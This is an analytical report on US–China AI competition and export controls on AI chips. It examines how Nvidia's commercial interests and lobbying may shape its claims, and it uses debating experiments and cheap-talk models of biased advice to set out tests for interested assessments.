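# Who gains from playing down US–China AI competition, and whether it distorts their assessments

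## What can be played down, and the chip rules in dispute

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's purchases of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. These export controls require sellers to obtain a licence before shipping certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale. Supporters say the controls keep China's armed forces and AI laboratories behind. Opponents say they deprive American firms of a market and spur China to build its own chips. Some people who play down the competition stand to gain money, access or state power if others share their view. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are true.

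Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told members of Congress in written remarks on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia is determined to help keep America in the lead on AI, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In the same remarks he opposed a ban on all chip sales to China. He accepted that national security sets some boundaries, and within them, he wrote, "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete". These positions look hard to combine, because selling chips to the other side seems reckless if the race matters that much. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew that conclusion two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her charge that Huang had spent years raising his company's profits at the expense of national security.

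Huang's two positions answer different questions, however. Talk of "AI competition with China" runs together at least five claims:

1. The United States has a large lead.
2. Much is at stake, above all in military and cyber use.
3. The rivalry between the two states is hostile.
4. Export controls slow China down.
5. Controlled chips leak to buyers whom the rules exclude.

Huang thinks the stakes are high but that a ban on chip sales would do little good, because he expects it to push China into building up its own chip industry. He can therefore consistently want to win the race and keep selling to China. But his position depends on controls helping Chinese chipmakers more than they hold back Chinese AI, and on the chips Nvidia sells doing little for China's military.

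In the rest of this report, "downplaying" means describing one of the five things (the lead, the stakes, the hostility, the effect of controls, the leakage) as smaller than the evidence supports, so someone who calls the leakage small isn't downplaying it if it is in fact small.

### How the claims come apart

Few participants in the debate rate all five high or all five low. The size of the American lead, for instance, depends on the task. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Chen Jing as saying that processors from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running a finished model. He conceded that training the next generation of large models on them is harder. The article also relays the Chinese Commerce Ministry's complaint that new US controls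 disrupt the global chip supply chain. The article thus tells readers that China can replace many American chips and that losing them does wide damage, which makes the US lead look small and the effect of the controls look large.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, put the stakes as high as anyone at the December hearing. Whether one regards China as a competitor or an adversary, he said in the transcript that Hendrix published, "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". The Trump administration's stated aim is to win the AI race, but its cabinet members differ over how to treat China. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that when Trump was asked about his commerce and treasury secretaries in November 2026, he said that one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a blow-up.

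The effect of the controls and the amount of leakage are harder to judge separately, because each bears on the other. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank and an advocate of tighter controls, rates both high. In his June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) argued that the controls are having an effect, citing Chinese complaints about chip shortages. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power. These claims are consistent if, as Feith believes, the controls would have worked much better without the smuggling. An opponent of controls who rates both low must hold that Chinese laboratories get their computing power in other ways, from Chinese chips, lawful purchases, or machines rented abroad.

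Both opponents and supporters of controls can use the claim that China is close behind. Opponents can say that the controls have failed, so America forgoes the revenue for nothing. Supporters can say that a few large shipments could erase a narrow lead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the second argument when he told senators in June 2026 that the American lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", as quoted by ABC News. Both sides can also use the claim that China is far behind. Feith takes the large gap between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's as proof that the controls work, while a seller could take the same gap as proof that China poses little danger. An observer can therefore infer little about an actor's interest from its opinion about the size of the lead, and more from the policy it bases on that opinion.

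Four groups gain when others accept a low estimate of one or more of the five:

- Nvidia gains sales if Washington comes to believe that selling chips to China is harmless or useful. In a single quarter of 2026 it shipped China $2.4 billion worth of one family of data-centre products, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*.
- Other firms and investors with Chinese revenue gain in the same way, among them the equipment makers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose machines manufacture chips.
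- Academics who rely on work with Chinese colleagues gain if the rivalry looks mild enough for that work to continue.
- The Chinese government gains access to technology, and standing abroad, if other countries see controls as futile and China as a partner.

### AI chips and compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters as huge amounts of text, images or other data run through the model. Inference, or running the finished model, uses the parameters to produce an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

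A chip's usefulness depends only partly on how fast it calculates. It must also fetch data from memory quickly, which matters a great deal in inference, and exchange data with other chips. Chen told the Global Times that training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

Compute is the total computing power available for AI, roughly the number of chips times the power of each. A developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith lists talent, capital, energy and data as the other ingredients of success in AI, and expects compute to decide the contest because America and its allies have so much more of it. Chips are also easier to keep from a rival than the other ingredients, because they are physical objects that only a few companies design and make, whereas ideas and engineers cross borders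 easily. However, a customer in one country can use chips in another by renting time on machines there. US rules left this remote access largely open until November 2026.

### The US rules in date order

The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers US export rules, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the equipment that makes them and computers that contain them. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. A year later the bureau tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. The bureau revised the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again in December 2024.

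In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up licensing for chip exports worldwide and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No full replacement followed for a year and a half, and the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it was unclear which earlier requirements still held.

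The administration also reversed itself on the H20, blocking its export in April 2025 and allowing it again in July. Feith, who supported the ban, points out that the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running AI models on a large scale, even though Nvidia had weakened the chip in other respects. Policy on a whole product line had changed and changed back within about three months, so a seller had good reason to care what a few officials believed about China.

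In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The approval took legal form on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now judge each application on its merits, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names three of them:

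- The exporter certifies that buyers in the United States have sufficient supply.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.
- Safeguards exist to check customers and to control remote access.

The total processing power sent to China also may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The exporter must confirm that no chip will reach a military or weapons-related user. By setting these conditions, BIS concedes that the stakes are real and that chips can leak. It also assumes that paperwork and testing can keep a Chinese buyer's chips away from China's armed forces, which many in Congress doubt.

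No H200 had reached China by April 2026, according to Feith, who thought resistance from Beijing might be part of the reason. Shipments followed, but on 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped them, although it still had the government's permission.

In the meantime, a dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had intensified. On 31 May 2026 the bureau published guidance that companies headquartered in China, and their subsidiaries, need a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery. Feith read this as the belated closing of a loophole. He said the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had apparently let subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H200. The bureau denied that the law had changed, and its spokesperson said in a statement printed by Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified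 requirements in place since 2023. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also traces the requirement to November 2023. The disagreement affects any count of leaked chips, because unlicensed sales to these subsidiaries used a loophole on Feith's reading but broke the rules on the bureau's.

The newest rule dates from 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. Huang had resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives military and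 intelligence reasons for the change and mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

The rule deals mainly with remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips, which matches a TechCrunch estimate reported by Inquisitr. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its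 chips over several sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops and posts on social media, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat.

The other large change concerns diversion, in which controlled chips reach a buyer or country that the rules forbid, usually through a third country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made by foreign factories, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

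China's Commerce Ministry declared its "firm opposition" the next day, Tao and Chi reported. American companies can still try to change the terms, because the rule is interim and the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has advised the industry to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

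## How an interest can distort an assessment, and how to tell

An actor has an interest in a belief if the actor gains money, access, a better career or state power when other people adopt it. The gain has to depend on the belief, so a firm with Chinese revenue would have no interest of this kind if it could sell the same chips whatever Washington thought of China.

Distortion is a gap between what an actor says and what the evidence available to it supports, when that gap favours the actor's interests. It can involve lying, but people can also distort sincerely. A forecaster who misjudges China's chip production because the factories keep their output secret may have read the available evidence correctly, and so made an honest error. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth over time, so a long run of errors that all favour the forecaster needs another explanation. Some claims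 that benefit the speaker are also true. Nvidia would earn more if Congress accepted Huang's statement that America is stronger when its companies compete, but the statement may still be correct.

The word "available" matters because actors know different things. A chip company knows its own orders and customers far better than outsiders do, so a wrong statement about them is less excusable than a wrong guess about China's military plans.

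### Four routes, and silence

The most obvious way an interest can distort an assessment is by leading someone to deliberately misstate what they believe. Proving this is hard because it requires evidence of what they believed at the time.

Selective disclosure can mislead without any false statement. For example, a seller of the H20 could truthfully call it a weakened chip and leave out its fast memory. A listener who checked every word would find no errors but would still underestimate the chip's value to China.

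People can also persuade themselves, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested for this at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side and give it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One statement, for a debate on free movement in the European Union, was about the share of British survey respondents who said the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. Debaters thought statements were more likely to be true if they helped their assigned side. They also became more confident that other teams arguing that side would win. Both effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a third measure, gifts to charities connected with the topic, showed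 only weak signs of the bias.

But the bias was hard to remove. It stayed about the same size after debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros didn't change it much either. Experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted less, but their confidence shifted just as much. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to preparation, because debaters had thought up more arguments for their own side and failed to allow for that. An executive or diplomat prepares one side of a case for years. The experiment didn't measure how much larger that makes the effect, but it does show that a speaker's obvious sincerity is poor evidence of accuracy.

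Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored better. Employers who want persuasive advocates may therefore end up with believers through selection, the remaining route. People who already hold a view choose the job or field that suits it, and the interest changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of 100 specialists think chip sales to China are harmless, and a chip company hires its policy staff only from those 30. Its staff will be sincere and unanimous, although most of the field disagrees. A staff member who held the view long before taking the salary can fairly deny having sold out, but an outsider can still learn very little about China from the staff's unanimity.

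An interest can also distort an assessment through silence, when a speaker who depends on someone's goodwill avoids an unwelcome subject. Stock-market analysts have long faced this pressure. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) reviews research reporting that company managers used to "freeze out" analysts who didn't recommend their shares. China scholars who need visas and interviews can face a similar choice. Silence leaves no false or slanted statement to examine, so an observer can detect it only by comparison, for example with what similar people discuss when they don't need the access.

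### How much an interested adviser can convey

Listeners who know about an interest can allow for it, but this protects them less than one might expect. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something slightly different. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains the simplest version, the uniform-quadratic case, which fits chip sales well.

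Suppose the danger of selling a certain chip to China is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst case), with every value equally likely. A chip seller knows the number, but the official who must decide how strict the rules will be, also on a scale from 0 to 1, does not. The official wants strictness to equal danger, and suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference. The seller agrees that more dangerous chips call for stricter rules, but always wants them laxer than the official does by a fixed amount b, the bias, which the official knows. The seller can make any claim about the danger without penalty, and the official can't check it.

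Suppose that b is 0.1 and the official takes the seller's figure at face value. When the danger is 0.6, the seller wants a strictness of 0.5 and so reports 0.5. If the official corrects for this by adding 0.1, the seller reports 0.4. The official must then correct again, and soon can't learn anything about the danger from an exact figure.

A rougher message can still work, with the seller saying only "low" for a danger below 0.7 or "high" for one above it. The official responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.35, the midpoint between 0 and 0.7, and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoint between 0.7 and 1. A seller who sees a danger of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so either message is equally good. The seller prefers to say "low" at any lower danger and "high" at any higher one. Neither party can gain by departing from this pattern, so the official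 can rely on the seller's word without checking it. The official's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no advice to 0.031.

For a hawk, who wants the rules stricter by 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 instead. The direction of the bias therefore determines which message is more informative. A seller's "low" covers 70% of the scale and "high" only 30%, so the official can narrow down the danger much more from a seller's warning than from a reassurance. The official learns more from a hawk when the message is a reassurance.

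Could the seller use more than two messages? Each message covers a range of the scale, and each range must be longer than its neighbour by 4b, with the longer ranges on the side towards which the adviser wants to pull the decision. Otherwise an adviser at a boundary would always choose the more favourable message. If the shortest range has length d, then N ranges have lengths d, d + 4b, d + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

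Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d must be greater than zero, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1 the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the seller can use at most two; three would need a bias below one-twelfth. With b = 0.25 even two messages fail, because the left-hand side is exactly 1. The seller's unchecked claims then cannot credibly distinguish a safe chip from a dangerous one, so the official does best to ignore them and choose 0.5. This happens even though both agree that more dangerous chips need stricter rules and differ by only a quarter of the scale on how strict the rules should be.

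The official in this model learns less than a neutral adviser could have conveyed, but isn't misled on average, because the official knows the adviser's bias and discounts for it. Real audiences often fail to do this. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors, unlike large ones, didn't correct for the inflated level of analysts' share recommendations. The model also can't supply a percentage by which to discount what Nvidia or Beijing says, because b measures disagreement over policy, and a company's revenue is at most a rough guide to that.

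### Opposed advisers and checkable claims

Adding an adviser with the opposite bias can recover much of the lost information. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who hears two informed experts in turn, and the paper's 1999 version sets out how the experts can keep each other honest.

Suppose an official wants the strictness of the rules to equal the danger, a seller wants them 0.25 laxer than that, and a hawk wants them 0.25 stricter. Either adviser alone would convey nothing. But suppose the seller names a figure first, the hawk hears it, and the official adopts it unless the hawk names one at least 0.5 higher, which the official then adopts instead. If the danger is 0.4, the hawk wants a strictness of 0.65. When the seller truthfully says 0.4, the hawk can accept that or raise it to 0.9. Both are 0.25 away from what the hawk wants, so objecting gains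 nothing. If the seller says 0.3 instead, the hawk can object with 0.8, which is much closer to 0.65 than 0.3 is. The seller would then face rules twice as strict as the 0.4 that telling the truth would have produced, and so tells the truth.

This works for any danger below 1 − 2b, where b is the hawk's bias, so in this example it works below 0.5. Above that point, the threat fails because the hawk would have to name a figure beyond the end of the scale, and the official learns only that the danger is high. Krishna and Morgan show that if each adviser's bias is at least half the scale, the official learns nothing from consulting one or both.

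In the model, adding a more biased adviser to a less biased one on the same side never improves the decision. If a chip designer, an equipment maker and an investor all want laxer rules, their agreement therefore adds little to the word of the one with the smallest stake. This result assumes that the advisers know exactly the same facts. An equipment maker may know things about Chinese factories that Nvidia doesn't, and its evidence would then be useful even though it shares Nvidia's interest in laxer rules.

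All of this concerns claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose everyone knows that each company has measured how useful its chip would be to an army, and that it can publish or withhold the result but can't falsify it. Companies with harmless chips will publish. An official will then assume that a silent company's chip is more dangerous than average, which gives companies with middling chips a reason to publish too. The process repeats until only the company with the most dangerous chip has nothing to gain by publishing, and the official can infer its result from its silence.

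The argument holds only if the audience knows the evidence exists. If a company can plausibly say it never measured its chip, its silence isn't an admission, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to measure. A company's failure to produce a figure is therefore stronger evidence of a bad result when it must have the figure than when it may never have collected it.

### Five tests

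Observers can rarely see an actor's private beliefs, but they can ask five questions about its public record:

1. Does the claim change when the actor's interest changes?
2. Does the actor tell different audiences different things?
3. Does the actor repeat the claim in filings or testimony, where a false statement can bring a legal penalty?
4. Do people without the stake arrive at similar estimates?
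5. Does the actor ever say things that cost it something?

A bad result doesn't make the claim false. An official who gets worthless advice should rely on the other evidence, and shouldn't treat the advice as a reason to believe the opposite.

The debating competitions isolate the effect of a changed interest, because a lottery decides who argues which side. Policy changes sometimes come close to doing the same. During the three-month ban on the H20, neither the Chinese army's needs nor the output of Chinese chip factories can have changed much. If an actor's description of them changed a great deal, new evidence is unlikely to be the reason. Over longer periods, the effect of an interest is harder to isolate, because interests and facts change together. A ban that shuts an American seller out of a market also gives Chinese firms a reason to build substitutes, so the seller may have good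 grounds for rating Chinese competition higher after the ban. An unchanged view also proves little, because someone who chose a job because of that view will keep stating it whatever happens to the employer's sales.

Comparing what someone tells different audiences can separate calculated distortion from sincere bias. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied stock analysts, who publish both recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares and forecasts of its earnings. The company's managers like a high recommendation, but shortly before results they prefer a low forecast, which the company can then beat. A sincerely optimistic analyst would give a high recommendation and a high forecast. In data from 1994 to 2002, among analysts whose own firm had underwritten the company's securities, those with the most positive recommendations made the lowest forecasts. Analysts without that tie showed no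 such pattern as a group. The pattern also persisted in individual analysts, so a record of telling different audiences different things is some guide to the next statement. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes the tension between analysts' public advice, which is often too optimistic, and the useful information they give fund managers privately.

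Contradictory statements to different audiences are strong evidence of calculation, but consistent ones don't rule it out, since an actor can mislead everyone in the same way. An apparent contradiction may be innocent if investors asked about next year's sales and senators asked about the next decade. The private statement isn't always the honest one. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) show in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* that an adviser who could convey nothing to either of two listeners in private may be able to inform both in public, where a distortion that suits the adviser with one listener can backfire with the other.

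Legal liability makes a claim somewhat less like free talk and more like the claims that Grossman and Milgrom described. A company that misleads its shareholders in a filing with the US securities regulator risks lawsuits and fines, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime. So if an executive says something confidently on a podcast but the company's lawyers leave it out of the annual report, the omission is informative. But these penalties apply mainly to false statements of fact. Much of the argument over China concerns forecasts and opinions, for which American law gives companies considerable protection. Filings can also be slanted towards warnings, because shareholders may sue over a risk that the company failed to mention but seldom over one that it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, and a filing that warns of strong Chinese competitors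 may reflect that caution more than the company's best estimate.

An estimate from someone with nothing to gain is the most direct check on what the evidence supports, if such a person exists and knows enough. But the best-informed people often have an interest in the answer, and those who look independent may have other stakes, such as a think tank's reputation for hawkishness or an AI laboratory's interest in its Chinese rivals being short of chips. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that between 44% and 76% of the analysts without underwriting ties, depending on the measure, still showed signs of strategic distortion. Where no neutral estimate exists, a point that both a seller and a hawk concede is a fair substitute, because each had a reason to contest it.

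Statements against interest deserve more weight because, as the two-message example showed, a seller's warning is better evidence of how great the danger is than a seller's reassurance. But it can be hard to decide what the interest is. A chip seller's praise for its Chinese rivals can serve the seller's interest, even though it seems like bad news for shareholders. The praise supports the argument that export controls have failed, and that argument could win the seller its Chinese market back. An actor can also make small concessions so that its larger claims are more credible. A statement counts as one against interest only if the actor would lose on balance if everyone who heard it believed it.

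## What Nvidia earns from China and how it lobbies

Nvidia's stake in the China debate is the money it would gain or lose if Washington changed its rules. Its filings show what Chinese customers have already bought, but the sales that looser rules would bring can only be estimated, and the best-known estimate comes from Huang himself.

### A shrinking share of a much larger company

China once brought in roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business, Quartz reported. Nvidia's annual report includes figures for the years since the October 2022 controls in a note titled *Segment Information*. The company's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

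| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in fiscal 2026, mainly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. Sales to China fell by $5.4 billion while total revenue rose by $85 billion. If sales to China had held steady, their share would still have dropped to about 11%. Sales to China had doubled in fiscal 2025, while export controls were in force all year.

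These figures depend on how Nvidia assigns revenue to countries. Since late 2025 it has used the location of the customer's headquarters. Before that it used the billing address, and its original report for fiscal 2025 put revenue from China at $17.1 billion, almost $8 billion less than the table shows. Neither method identifies a chip's final user, so revenue from a server that a Taiwanese company buys and resells to a Chinese one counts as Taiwanese.

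Culper Research alleges that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue from computing products, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. That would be at least $32 billion, whereas Nvidia reported $19.7 billion in revenue from China for all its products. Senator Warren cited the allegation in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee. But Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

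### What the H20 and H200 brought in

When the US government blocked exports of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of the chip, which it had designed for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus chips and purchase commitments, according to its quarterly report for July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The charge was about a tenth of revenue in the quarter when Nvidia took it, and the company still made a net profit of $18.8 billion that quarter.

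Lifting the block helped Nvidia very little. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. By late October Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s under licence, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's accounts, and the government's share of that would be $7.5 million. Quartz reported that Beijing had meanwhile warned state-linked firms against Nvidia's products and urged them to buy Chinese chips.

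In the same month as the revenue deal, Huang suggested that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year, "if we were able to address it with competitive products" (Fortune, 2025). That is equal to 38% of Nvidia's total sales in fiscal 2025, but the rules then allowed the company to offer China only weakened chips. Huang also said, "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China," and called any sales there a bonus, Quartz reported. The statements are consistent because the $50 billion was an estimate of the potential market, but only that estimate gives Congress a reason to relax the rules.

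The H200, approved that December, came with a larger payment to the US government. Each chip has to pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25% tariff on entry. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of this cost on to customers. It also took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of fiscal 2027 as demand weakened. In the quarter to July 2026, sales to China of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue. Nvidia said this was because the Chinese government had restricted purchases.

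Sales then picked up. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. Total revenue had grown by $19.6 billion in three months, eight times the Hopper sales. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

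Nvidia can therefore do without China, at least for now, but it would still gain a lot from an open Chinese market. An extra $50 billion a year from China would add about 11% to revenue at the October quarter's pace. But that gain depends on Beijing as well as Washington. For much of 2026 Nvidia held licences it couldn't fully use because Beijing stood in the way, so persuading more senators that the H200 was harmless would have sold few extra chips. Days before the approval, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025).

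### Lobbying, and two bills

Nvidia spent about $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, roughly seven times as much as in 2024. That is still a tiny sum for a company that took in as much every 12 minutes. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.25 million, compared with $1.97 million by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and favours tighter chip controls. Meta spent $5.99 million and Google $3.57 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

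So Nvidia's side did not simply outspend the other. But the two totals are a poor measure of the contest over chips, because Anthropic also lobbied on cybersecurity, safety standards, defence procurement and health care. Some of the lobbying it listed under export controls may not have concerned China's access to chips either, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company had to take models offline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because Chinese laboratories that are short of chips are weaker competitors.

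In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). To get a licence to sell an advanced chip to China or another country of concern, a chipmaker would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy first, that it had no backlog of their orders, and that the foreign buyer wasn't getting better terms. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill in October, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text in December.

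Nvidia said that the GAIN AI Act addressed a problem that didn't exist, because its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of anything. It compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called a policy based on "doomer science fiction". ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) The case for the act rests on the worry that chips are scarce and that each one sold to China leaves one fewer for an American buyer, which people can share without fearing an AI catastrophe.

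That worry can be partly checked. In its July 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia said it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints" on its newest systems. This shows that Nvidia cannot always meet American demand, though it doesn't refute what the company said a year earlier, when the chips it could sell to China were older and weaker. Older chips worsen the shortage if they compete with newer ones for memory or factory capacity. The January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted much of the bill's idea by requiring a certificate of sufficient American supply and capping the volume sent to China.

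Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of controlled chips after export. It would also have required exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when they learned that a chip had been diverted. Congress had enacted neither bill by the end of 2025.

Nvidia's best-known argument against building controls into chips was about "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The company said "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers could find it and use it (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That is a serious engineering objection to kill switches, but it has less force against location checks, which needn't let anyone disable a chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist both. Beijing was already warning Chinese firms that Nvidia's chips were a security risk,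 and chips that American officials could locate would have been even harder to sell there.

### Huang's access to the president

Lobbying totals are a poor measure of a chief executive's influence, because a meeting with the president costs almost nothing. When Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Fortune (2025) guessed that Huang might soon visit Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and discussed export controls, but wouldn't give reporters details. Five days later Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Fortune (2025) wrote that the approval reflected Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president.

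Huang's relationship with Trump survived the scandal of November 2026. Trump phoned Huang twice during the 11 days Huang was out of the job, according to Huang's testimony to senators (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Vice President JD Vance offered to make administration officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Trump also publicly pushed for Huang's reinstatement and likened him to the baseball star Babe Ruth.

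This shows that Huang could put his case to the president whenever it mattered, but not that he changed the president's mind. Officials had been discussing H200 sales before the December meeting, so the idea didn't originate there. The administration also had its own reasons to allow the sales, including its dealings with Beijing and the payment it would collect on every chip. And Huang's access didn't always get Nvidia what it wanted. The government blocked H20 sales in April 2025. It issued the remote access rule in November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, so officials had presumably been drafting it while he was still in charge.

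Lobbying in private is itself a problem. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a seller tells the truth because a hawk hears the claim and can dispute it. When a chief executive phones the president, there may be no hawk on the call, and outsiders can't check afterwards whether the facts he gave were accurate. Congress may learn more from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

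### The change of position in late 2026

In September 2025 Huang called for fewer controls on Nvidia's chips and said the government should let the company "compete" in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). He argued mainly that keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology would hold back China's own chip industry.

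On 30 November 2026, a week after Huang's reinstatement and the day before he faced Congress, Nvidia changed its position. It expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It said it would apply the new remote access rule worldwide, and it backed legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It also made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) called the measures a pivot for Huang after long lobbying for looser rules. Bloomberg's reporters also saw a shift, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

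In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate three days later, Huang (2026) set out three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country; and open models, which anyone can download and run, matter to America's freedom to innovate. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply fully with it. He didn't ask for any rule to be loosened.

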